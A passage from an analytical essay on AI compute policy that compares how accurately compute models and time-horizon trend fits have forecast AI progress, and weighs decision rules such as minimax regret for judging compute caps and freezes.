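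The weakness matters more for a cap than for a duty threshold. With a duty threshold, regulators can correct mistakes. The European law, for example, lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate smaller models. With a cap, regulators can't correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous model below the line, because the model already exists by the time anyone tests it. Barnett considers it very hard to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

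*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of performance. A forecaster can do this roughly by dividing the gap by r, the amount of training compute that extra inference can replace:

t = ln(needed compute / (cap × r)) / ln a

If heavy inference could substitute for ten times the training compute, a hundredfold gap would shrink to tenfold and every time in the first row of the earlier table would halve, to 2.1 years, 1.3 years or about seven months. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference may themselves need large clusters that inspectors already monitor, which would be a partial safeguard. That safeguard is weakening as hardware improves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity, so an inference limit written in FLOP would also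 have to fall.

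## How accurate compute models and trend fits have been

Nobody can directly score a forecast of the delay that a cap causes, because only one outcome, with the cap or without it, ever happens. But a forecaster can rerun an old compute model using the compute that developers actually used instead of the compute it assumed. This helps show whether a bad forecast came from wrong inputs or from a wrong link between compute and capability.

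### What a rerun can show

Let x̂ be the compute that a forecaster expected, x the compute that developers used, f the model and y the outcome. The forecast error then splits into two parts:

y − f(x̂) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f(x̂)]

The link error is y − f(x), and the input error is f(x) − f(x̂). A policy works by changing x, so a forecast of its effect depends mostly on the link f.

A forecast can be accurate because an error in predicted compute cancels an error in the assumed link between compute and capability. Suppose a model starts from a one-hour time horizon, assumes that the horizon doubles whenever compute doubles, and expects compute to quadruple in a year. It forecasts a four-hour horizon. Compute only doubles, but the horizon still reaches four hours. Rerunning the model with the actual compute gives two hours, so the link was wrong by a factor of two. A minister who had used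 this model to judge a cut in compute growth would have expected far too large an effect.

Reruns also have limits. If compute grows at its usual rate, they can't distinguish a model in which compute drives everything from one in which methods improve with time alone. The result depends on which inputs are replaced, too. Some compute models treat the efficiency of methods as a separate input that rises with time. Entering the true gains in efficiency improves the forecast date, but it doesn't test whether methods would have improved as fast with fewer chips, which is the minister's question. A stricter test would enter only the actual compute and have the model predict the gains in efficiency.

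### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, whose time-horizon forecast for 2026 appears above, published a much longer-range compute model in 2020. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, so the report became known as Bio Anchors. She then projected when developers would have that much effective compute, and her median estimate was 2050.

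The 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with data that Epoch AI collected later. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox. The 2.8 in the table is her total divided by her figure for methods.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's expectation | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

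On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from methods. The rest came from compute, partly because Cotra did not consider that developers might train for longer. If transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 had, reaching it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Her forecast of the level of compute was much better. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released early that year, is 4.6 × 10^26. Some of this accuracy was luck, because by 2023 chips already gave more FLOP per dollar than she had first assumed, while the largest runs cost far less than $1 billion.

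Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on a study of ImageNet, in which the compute needed for a fixed score had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve performance on a narrow test more easily than general ability. But language models improved faster than ImageNet classifiers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that ImageNet had become an easy task with few gains left, while frontier AI still had plenty. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in a 2023 model, with a median guess that progress towards transformative AI would be about two-thirds as fast as in computer vision.

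Cotra warned readers that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, but she thought the price of hardware was the input most likely to be knowably wrong. A modeller's doubts are evidently an imperfect guide to which input will fail. Cotra also entered the main growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in an early critique that this made the model overconfident, and the model did give less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today.

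Nobody can yet test Cotra's link from effective compute to capability, because transformative AI has not arrived. The blog post treats her model as nearly proven right because correcting the growth rates gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect, but that is only agreement with current opinion.

### The inputs in the 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions. Some questions covered inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar (2023) compared the answers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

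| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters, median | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $61 million in 2023 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 revision) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | above the XPT's 90% interval by 2023 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 9 months to 3 years, over 2015–2022 |
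| Time for compute to halve in price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | – |
| Time for the compute a task needs to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 months |

The spending estimates in the last column come from Epoch AI. The tournament's questions didn't match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, they used retail chip prices, while large companies get discounts, and the question on methods covered only ImageNet.

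The superforecasters underestimated compute even though they made their forecasts two years after Cotra's report. Their medians imply that the largest run at the end of 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a nineteenth of Grok-3's compute, and that the largest run would grow by about 29% a year. On that path, no model would have crossed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP until about 2030, but Grok-3 crossed it in early 2025. A legislator relying on these medians would have expected a 10^26 FLOP cap to restrict nobody for years.

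Their rate for methods was closer than Cotra's, but combining it with her compute growth would still have given effective compute growth of about 4.3 a year, far below 10.7.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090. Using the ends of their 90% intervals gives medians from 2065 to after 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, and spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input. The superforecasters apparently didn't accept her link between compute and transformative AI either. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Their own median answer was 3.75%, although the survey defined transformative AI by economic growth above 15% a year.

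Using subject experts instead of general forecasters might not have helped much. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered topics including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so the finding may not hold for compute.

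### Davidson's model and GATE

In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, methods improve in response to research spending and AI's own contribution, so in principle it is better suited to policy questions than Cotra's model. It first predicted human-level AI in 2040 according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, or 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

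That revision is only partly a rerun, because Crox changed not only the growth rates of compute and methods but also the effective compute needed for full automation, which he cut from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. He got the lower figure by judging that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then using Davidson's own curve to work out how far they were from full automation.

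| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Newer growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The corrected growth rates account for about half of the move. The other half depends on the 2.5% share, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. If the true share were much lower, the date would move back towards 2034. The blog post's claim that wrong growth rates explain the whole error is therefore too generous. Crox also had to enter the faster progress in methods himself, although Davidson's main addition to Cotra's model was predicting that progress from research inputs.

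Forecasts from other compute models have also moved by several years. Epoch AI's 2023 model, which derives the compute requirement from how closely a language model can imitate human writing, gives a median of 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. The model gave 2036 with an earlier set of default inputs, before Epoch AI raised its assumed growth in training investment from 34–91% a year to 146–246% and made smaller corrections to the model. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that also includes AI's effect on research, gives 2034 with its median settings. It is too early to test either date.

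*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the record of this family of forecasts as surprisingly good, citing Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec, another pioneer of the method, predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts look good mainly because their dates match what many people now expect, which is the same weak test that Cotra's corrected model passes.

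### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its model of April 2025 put the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027 with one author's median settings. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The project broke down the five years:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years later |
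| Experiment compute becomes an input | about 1 year later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year later |

Only the third row is an input error in the sense of the formula above. Most of the shift came from the link. The earlier model implicitly assumed that better methods never get harder to find, so a doubling of research speed would double progress indefinitely. It also incorrectly estimated AI's help between the present and the milestone, which gave AI too large a role too early. Both were errors in the model's logic, so finding them required no rerun or new data.

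The author who made the estimate had distrusted the April model enough to use 2030 instead of December 2028, the date it gave on the settings he was then citing. In December he thought this adjustment had been right, and he added a year and a half to the new model's date for the same reason. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. Adding time for unknown mistakes is sensible if past mistakes mostly made dates too early, but Cotra's and Davidson's errors made dates too late.

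### METR's trend

A trend in time horizons is much easier to score, because METR keeps publishing new measurements. The table starts from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and extends it at three doubling times: seven months, from METR's first fit; four months, which analysts have used for the period since 2024; and 89 days, from METR's January 2026 table, for the same period.

| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for September 2026 |
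|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.8 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 4 months | 9.8 hours | 32 hours |
| 89 days | 18 hours | 94 hours |
| Reported horizon | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month line was too low by a factor of about 2.5 after ten months and about four after 17 months. The 89-day line was too high by a factor of 1.5 after ten months and more than two after 17 months. The comparison is crude because it starts from a single model, METR has changed its tasks since, and the September figure has no published error range. METR's confidence interval for February is also wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. It excludes the seven-month forecast but includes the other two.

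Cotra's trend-based forecast for the end of 2026 did no better, because the reported horizon had reached her 80th percentile of 40 hours by September. She underestimated the pace of progress both with a compute model in 2020 and with a trend fit in 2026.

### Did compute speed up too?

The fall in doubling time from seven months to 89 days is also a test of compute models. In the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research and development compute, so if the horizon grows 2.4 times as fast, compute must also grow 2.4 times as fast.

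They found that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models had grown at nearly the same rate, so a time horizon that doubles every seven months corresponds to compute growing about 3.3-fold a year. The table shows how fast compute would have to grow to match the faster time-horizon trends if the two were strictly proportional.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Compute growth required per year | Over two years |
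|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 300 times |

Available estimates of compute growth are far below 17-fold or even 8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about 2.2-fold a year. If FLOP per dollar improves by a third each year, as Cotra assumes, OpenAI's compute grows about 2.9-fold a year. The largest training runs have grown about 3.6-fold a year. METR's study of Anthropic also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration since October 2025. Data on each laboratory's total research compute since 2024 is thin, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for strict proportionality to hold.

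METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days may be too short. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting method, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, but over two years a 20% cut lengthens the doubling time by only about four days. The more cautious four-month doubling time still requires compute to grow about twice as fast, on a log scale, as OpenAI's seems to have grown.

The result also weakens the derivation. Whitfill and colleagues inferred proportionality from two straight lines, one for compute and one for the horizon. If the horizon line bends upwards in 2024 and the compute line doesn't, either each doubling of compute now adds more capability than before or something else is contributing.

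Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is that developers began to scale up reinforcement learning quickly in 2024. If reinforcement learning starts with 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that ratio grows tenfold a year, the two use equal compute after two years. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute, and progress should slow down. In December 2025 he expected the slowdown to begin around then.

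The horizon may instead grow faster than exponentially by nature, because an AI that outperforms people at every task length would have an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo leaned against this explanation because other benchmarks, which have no such property, sped up at the same time. AI assistance with research could also be responsible, as METR believes it largely is at Anthropic. The latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is longer than 89 days but still much shorter than seven months. That gives Kokotajlo's explanation little support so far, although METR measured the latest doubling time on different tasks.

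The explanations have different consequences for policy. Suppose the old part of the trend, 1.7 doublings a year, still comes from compute, and the extra 2.4 doublings come from something that compute doesn't affect. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 112. If the whole trend were proportional to compute growth, the doubling time would rise to 178 days. Growth from a horizon of 40 hours to one of a month of work would take about seven weeks longer in the first case and six months longer in the second. But reinforcement learning and AI research assistants both run on chips. If they caused the acceleration, a chip shortage would slow them as well, and the delay would be between those two figures.

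The acceleration is therefore evidence against a fixed ratio between total compute and capability, but much weaker evidence against the idea that capability depends on compute. It is also evidence against the old trend line, which was off by the same amount.

### Both methods on the same milestone

A fair comparison requires both methods to forecast the same quantity for the same date from the same information. Whitfill and colleagues provide such a pair of forecasts for when AI will reach month-long tasks, 2029 from the trend fit and 2033 from the compute model. Neither date has arrived, but at the latest reported pace AI will reach the milestone in 2027, two years before the trend fit's date and six years before the compute model's.

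If the trend fit were more accurate in 2027, that would be weak evidence about the value of a compute variable, because the two forecasts are almost the same until OpenAI's planned slowdown in about 2028. Both would have predicted roughly 10 hours for September 2026. The four-year difference between them comes entirely from that slowdown, which hasn't started.

Compute models that take their capability measure from METR's data also inherit the trend's errors. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model predicts the Automated Coder in 2029 if the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, but in 2034 if it grows exponentially. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gives 2030. The choice of trend therefore moves the baseline forecast by up to five years, even with the compute path unchanged.

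The cases justify more trust in some outputs than in others. Trend fits that forecast the time horizon a year or so ahead are typically off by a factor of two to four, an error anyone can calculate, and a compute model calibrated to the same trend will be about as accurate. Compute models' forecasts of dates a decade or more ahead have shifted by five to ten years or more when their builders revised the models, and no outcome has yet shown which version was right. There is no comparable measure of error for their estimates of policy effects.

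A better test requires a case where compute departs from its trend. Chinese developers that rent chips abroad may provide one, since the American rule of November 2026 could cut their supply sharply. A forecaster could publish a trend fit and a compute model for a developer such as Moonshot before the cut takes full effect. A year later, the forecaster could measure the capabilities of Moonshot's models and rerun the compute model with the compute Moonshot actually obtained. If progress slowed about as much as the rerun predicted, the model's link between compute and progress would have passed a test that can't be applied to a trend fit, which has no compute variable. Moonshot would have to disclose its compute, and the forecaster would have to allow for American companies' tighter defences against distillation, which could slow Moonshot's progress at the same time.

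## How much accuracy to give up for a conditional answer

A trend fit may forecast the time horizon better than a compute model does, but only the compute model can estimate the effects of restricting chips. A government considering a restriction therefore seems to have to accept a worse forecast of where AI is heading to get that estimate. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, and some argue that forecasters can often avoid it.

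### Good forecasts with no policy content

Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, describe an artificial economy in which only the exchange rate drives national output. The economy then changes, without the forecaster knowing, so that only the interest rate drives output. Forecasts based on the exchange rate become biased. Predicting that output will stay at its latest value can be less biased, even though output in this economy doesn't depend on its own past. But that prediction is the same whatever the central bank does with interest rates, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a policy.

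The old model may still help the central bank. If raising the interest rate moves the exchange rate, the model predicts some response of output to the interest rate. According to Hendry and Mizon, that prediction is useful if it has the right sign and is no more than double the true response. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let r be the true effect of a measure and q the estimated effect. A forecaster who ignores the measure makes a squared error of r², and one who uses the estimate makes a squared error of (r − q)². The improvement is

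r² − (r − q)² = q·(2r − q)

which is positive when q lies between 0 and 2r. If a chip cut really delays a milestone by 12 months, an estimate of 20 months is better than no estimate, but an estimate of 25 months is worse.

Hendry and Mizon use a model of taxes and benefits to show that a model can be useful even if it forecasts badly. The model accurately predicts how a new tax rate changes revenue, but it might forecast next year's revenue poorly, because revenue also depends on consumer spending and inflation, which the model doesn't explain.

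They also describe a paradox. A finance minister sees the best available forecast, which comes from a purely statistical rule, and launches a major policy in response. The rule has no policy variable, so its forecast stays the same, and nobody would believe it. Their solution is to add the other model's estimate of the policy effect:

combined forecast = statistical forecast + (model with the policy − model without it)

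Any error in the model's baseline appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels.

For AI, the statistical forecast could extend the latest measured time horizon at the latest doubling time. This adapts quickly when the trend changes, but it is noisy. Hendry and Mizon analyse a rule that assumes growth next period will equal growth last period. After a sudden shift, its forecasts are unbiased, but their error variance is twice that of a correct model. They think it is worth accepting the extra variance when shifts are large. For example, after a 1984 law let British banks pay interest on current accounts, the money held in cash and these accounts rose by more than 40% in a couple of years, while the usual error of an economic equation is around 1%. The recent shift in the time horizon's doubling time was also large.

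### The break-even formula

Suppose a forecaster has to choose between a trend fit and a compute model. Let V_T and V_S be their average squared errors when there is no measure, and let p be the probability that the government takes the measure. If baseline errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the measure's effect, the expected squared errors are

trend fit: V_T + p·r²

compute model: V_S + p·(r − q)²

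The compute model wins when

p·q·(2r − q) > V_S − V_T

The left-hand side is the most a conditional answer is worth to the forecaster, and the right-hand side is the accuracy she gives up for it.

In this example, the unit is one doubling of the time horizon. Let V_T = 1 and V_S = 4, so the trend fit is typically off by a factor of two and the compute model by a factor of four. Suppose the measure actually lowers the horizon by four doublings (r = 4), which is a delay of 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and the compute model's estimate is six (q = 6). Then q·(2r − q) = 6 × 2 = 12, and the compute model is more accurate if 12p > 3, that is, if p is above 0.25.

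| Probability of the measure | Trend fit | Compute model | Trend fit plus q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 17 | 8 | 5 |

Adding a relevant variable to a model can increase its baseline error. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated thousands of short data series from a process with two coefficients. With samples of 50 or 100 observations, a model with only one of the coefficients often forecast better, because the error from estimating the second coefficient outweighed the benefit of including it. This happened less often in the larger samples. Forecasters have far fewer than 50 good measurements of frontier time horizons, so adding compute to a model could reduce its accuracy in the same way, even if compute matters a great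 deal.

The formula also shows when a compute model can't make up for its lost accuracy. If the horizon doubles three times a year, halving compute growth for one year removes at most 1.5 doublings. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would gain only 1.5², or 2.25, which is less than the 3 given up here. Over two years the loss could reach three doublings. A perfect estimate would then gain 9p, so the compute model would be the better choice if p were above one third. Only large and lasting measures therefore justify a less accurate baseline.

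Nobody knows r in advance, but the forecaster can use her average guess. If q equals that average, the left-hand side becomes p·q². Her uncertainty about r drops out because it adds the same amount to both methods' errors. An uncertain estimate is therefore worth using if it is right on average, but even a precise one may not be if it is systematically too high.

### Adding the effect to the trend

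The last column of the table uses Hendry and Mizon's method. Its expected squared error is V_T + p·(r − q)², which is smaller than the compute model's whenever V_T is smaller than V_S, and smaller than the trend fit's whenever q is between 0 and 2r. In the example, its error is smaller than the compute model's in every row and smaller than the trend fit's in every row except the first, where they tie. If the method works, getting a conditional answer doesn't require giving up any accuracy.

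Hendry and Mizon advise against averaging the two forecasts instead, because the average keeps half of each one's bias. In the example, though, averaging can be more accurate than adding q to the trend fit. If the two baseline errors are independent, the average has an expected squared error of 1.25 + p, which is lower than that of the trend fit plus q once p is above about 0.08. This happens only because q is too high, and the average uses half of it, 3, which is closer to the true value of 4. If q were exactly 4, the average would have an error of 1.25 + 4p, against 1 for the trend fit plus q. A forecaster who suspects that her estimate is too high does better to reduce it directly, since the trend fit plus half of q has an error of 1 + p, which is lower than the average's at every p.

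### When the estimated effect doesn't fit the trend

Hendry and Mizon's result holds only if the policy doesn't change how the economy responds to policy. They warn that the gain will be smaller in practice, and that a policy model is invalid if it gets the causes wrong or if its coefficients change with the policy. AI policy raises several problems of this kind.

The effect of a measure can depend on the baseline. In the AI Futures Model, a freeze in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by nine years and a freeze in 2029 delays it by one year, both relative to a baseline arrival in 2030. If a trend fit puts the milestone at the end of 2028, the 2029 freeze would start too late to delay it, so adding a year would be wrong. Before applying the measure, the forecaster should adjust the compute model until its path without the measure matches the trend.

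To make this adjustment, a forecaster needs a view on why the trend and the model differed. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and is doubling every 3.6 months, while the compute model still assumes the old seven-month doubling time. Suppose also that compute drives all of the old trend, and that a government halves compute growth for a year.

| Forecast for one year later | Time horizon |
|---|---|
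| Latest trend, no measure | 403 hours |
| Latest trend, minus the effect estimated on the old trend | 223 hours |
| Latest trend with its growth rate halved | 127 hours |

The forecast of 223 hours is right if the recent acceleration has nothing to do with compute, and the forecast of 127 hours is right if compute explains all of it. Whitfill and colleagues take the approach in the last row, which builds the policy adjustment into a trend fit, so their forecast matches the trend fit when compute stays on its old path. Adding a policy adjustment to a trend keeps the accurate baseline, but the forecaster still has to decide what causes the trend.

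Past data may also already reflect the policy. For example, a trend fitted to Chinese models since the first American chip controls includes some of the effect of the lost compute, so adding a model's full estimate of the controls' effect would count that part twice. In the earlier example, suppose the trend contains half of the true effect, leaving two doublings. The estimate of six is then three times the remaining effect, and adding it raises the squared error under the measure from 5 to 17. A compute model can avoid this problem if the forecaster enters the compute that Chinese developers actually had.

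Finally, a large measure can change the rate of progress, so no single value of q is right for every date. In the extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues, better methods stop helping once A reaches C. If A is a quarter of C when a freeze begins and methods improve threefold a year, progress continues for ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months, and then stops. A forecast of the trend plus a modest effect would still look accurate after a year but would fail about three months later, when progress stopped. In this case, even a leap in methods from automated AI research would not help much until developers had more compute.

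Standard statistical tests may not reveal that q is wrong. Hendry simulated an economy with 120 observations and changed the sign of almost every response halfway through. The tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time. A model fitted to the whole period sometimes reproduced the old responses and sometimes the new ones, and advice based on it would have misled policymakers. The time-horizon record is much shorter than 120 observations, so a good forecasting record or a stable fit is weak evidence that a model gets even the sign of a policy effect right.

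For a small measure that starts soon and isn't already reflected in the data, the trend plus an estimated effect is probably the best forecast. For a long freeze or a deep cut, the forecaster needs to run a full compute model from the trend's baseline, and the model's assumptions about methods will matter more than the accuracy of the trend.

### When a wrong baseline leads to a wrong decision

In *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) describe a harm from bad forecasts that the formula leaves out. They note that agencies usually publish a forecast with a story that explains it, and use the story to justify a policy. They call the forecast and story together a forediction. When the forecast fails badly, the model may still be sound, but the story almost never is, so the policy loses its justification.

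In their example, an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded on the way to the moon, and NASA's forecast of when the astronauts would land was completely wrong. The explosion refuted NASA's account of what the mission would achieve but not Newton's laws, and NASA used the same laws and algorithms to bring the crew home.

Castle and colleagues also cite a study of the Federal Reserve, which found that the Fed's staff overpredicted output and inflation in 2007–08. According to the study, this made policy much too tight and cut real growth by almost 1.5 percentage points. Other economists have shown that bad forecasters can be good policymakers, but Castle and colleagues think this is less likely when forecasts fail systematically.

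The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government plans to freeze compute two years before the Automated Coder and forecasts that milestone for 2031, so it starts the freeze in 2029. If the milestone were actually due in 2030, the freeze would start a year late, and in the AI Futures Model a late start sharply reduces the delay a freeze achieves. The government could lose most of the benefit because its baseline was wrong, even with a perfect model of what a freeze does. A measure whose start depends on the capability level therefore needs an accurate baseline as well as a good estimate of the effect. A baseline error matters much less for a measure that starts on a fixed date and slows all later progress in proportion.

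### What the decision needs

The probability p matters to someone who will be judged on the forecast, but not to the minister who decides whether the measure happens. She needs to know the measure's effect, though often not its exact size. Its sign, the ranking of the options, or whether the delay will exceed some number of months may be enough.

In nearly all compute models, less compute slows AI progress or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. Whether it lowers risk is less certain, so a minister who cares about risk can't rely on the capability effect alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a laboratory whose compute keeps growing during a pause. The pause lengthens the time the laboratory spends with a dangerous model, but afterwards the laboratory passes through later milestones faster, shortening its exposure there. In the paper's example, where research during the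 pause produces no knowledge, a pause that starts before month 12.8 lowers risk and a later one raises it. This result assumes that the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed. If faster progress were disproportionately dangerous, even an early pause could do harm.

Ranking options is often easier than measuring their effects, and epidemiologists have tested ways to use rankings. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* combines models' rankings of the options instead of averaging their projections. In one case, four models simulated a foot-and-mouth outbreak in a county like Cumbria, England, under five policies, such as culling livestock on infected farms or vaccinating animals within ten kilometres of them.

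Rankings can hide how much the options differ, though. In the earlier comparison of two ways of counting compute, a freeze on final training runs slows AI slightly more than a freeze on experiments in the model with separate inputs. In the model that uses only total compute, the doubling time is five times as long under the freeze on experiments as under the other freeze. A government that wants to slow AI and takes both models seriously should prefer the freeze on experiments, because it is nearly as good in the first model and far better in the second. That preference would be weaker if the government had good reason to think the total-only model was a poor guide to measures that affect one use of compute more than the other.

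Some decisions depend on a threshold in months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer that pauses alone while a rival six months behind keeps working. The rival overtakes after 12.0 months if a full-speed takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, lasts 18 months, and after 11.9 months if it lasts 36. The results are close partly because both versions assume the same six-month lag and the same 12-month catch-up time at the start of a pause. A leader considering a three-month pause could ignore the length of the takeoff, since three months is far below both thresholds. Whether the rival is really six months behind would matter much more.

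### Two decisions about the same freeze

Suppose a government needs three extra years before the Automated Coder arrives, to set up inspections of data centres. It would accept the economic cost of a compute freeze only if the freeze delayed the Automated Coder by those three years. The table compares the AI Futures Model with two other calculations, for a freeze in 2027, when the milestone is about three years away, and in 2029, when it is about 1.2 years away.

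In the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues, with β = 1, efficiency rises by a fixed amount each year if compute is frozen. If training compute had been growing fourfold a year and methods had been improving 3.5-fold, a milestone 1.2 years away would require about 24 times today's effective compute. Better methods alone would take (24 − 1) / ln 3.5, or about 18 years, to provide that. The remaining calculation assumes that compute accounts for only 53% of progress, the figure for methods that improve with time alone. A freeze then multiplies the remaining time by 1/(1 − 0.53), or about 2.1.

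| Model | Delay from a freeze in 2027 | Delay from a freeze in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | about 9 years | about 1 year |
| Whitfill's basic model | in effect permanent | about 17 years |
| Compute drives 53% of progress | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |

The models disagree by an enormous factor in 2027, but all give a delay of more than three years, so the government should make the same choice whichever model it believes. The calculation in which compute drives 53% of progress is close to the limit, because the delay would fall below three years if that share were less than half.

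For a 2029 freeze, the models disagree enough to reverse the government's choice. Under Whitfill's basic model, the freeze gives the government far more time than it needs, while under the other two it doesn't give enough. The models differ mainly on whether researchers and AI coders can keep improving methods without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only while compute, rather than labour, limits progress, and the AI Futures Model projects that AI will do much of the coding by 2029. That is a reason to give Whitfill's basic model less weight for the later freeze, though how much less is a matter of judgment. Research on how well AI labour replaces experiments could settle the decision, so it would be worth funding.

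### Manski's case against single numbers

Both methods in the break-even formula give a single best estimate, and the economist Charles Manski has long argued that policy analysis relies too heavily on such estimates. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Compute models illustrate this. In the table, for example, the doubling time starts at seven months and compute growth then halves.

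| Assumptions | New doubling time |
|---|---|
| Compute drives somewhere between none and all of progress | 7–14 months |
| Also, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, as in the Llama and Qwen test | 9.5–14 months |
| Also, better methods come only from experiment compute | 14 months |

Each added assumption narrows the range of answers, but the last assumption is much harder to defend than the first. Manski would have the forecaster stop at the range she can defend.

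He is equally critical of researchers who avoid strong assumptions by answering an easier question. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his key under a lamppost because the light is there, and quotes the statistician John Tukey's preference for "an approximate answer to the right question" over an exact answer to the wrong one. A trend fit gives a fairly exact answer to a question the minister didn't ask. The Llama and Qwen test has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a cap would also change how developers look for methods.

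*Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) lists "duelling certitudes" among the bad habits of policy analysis. Two groups that published 2039 and "never" for the same freeze, each without a range, would be an example. The criticism is fairer for the AI Futures Project's freeze forecasts, which it published without intervals, than for its tenfold-cut forecast, which had one.

A minister still has to decide when the range includes both good and bad outcomes. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule. For each option, she works out how far it falls short of the best choice under each possible model, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose the 2029 freeze is worth +10 if it gains three years and −4 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The largest shortfall is 4 for the freeze and 10 for doing nothing, so she would choose the freeze.

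| Option | If the AI Futures Model is right | If Whitfill's basic model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | loses 4, regret 4 | gains 10, regret 0 | 4 |
| No freeze | 0, regret 0 | 0, regret 10 | 10 |

The freeze is the better choice under this rule. A more cautious rule, which compares only the worst absolute outcomes, would favor no freeze, because its worst outcome is 0 and the freeze's is −4. Someone who assigned a probability to each model would choose the freeze if they gave Whitfill's model more than a 4/14, or about 29%, chance of being right.

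Manski also shows that a planner who can treat similar people differently would use both treatments under minimax regret. Here she would freeze 71% of developers, which reduces the largest regret to about 2.9. That calculation assumes that what happens to one developer doesn't affect the others. In AI, the unfrozen 29% could keep publishing methods or take the lead, so a split policy could fail to gain the three years in either model.

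The rule's main weakness is that it depends on which models the minister includes. If she added one in which a freeze drives research into secret projects and causes a loss of 30, the largest regret from freezing would rise to 30, and she would choose not to freeze, however unlikely that model was. Weighting the models by subjective probability handles unlikely ones better, but it requires the numbers that Manski distrusts. When experts can agree on rough probabilities, expected value seems the better rule. Minimax regret is more useful as a check on how much a decision depends on one model.

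### Reporting a range across models

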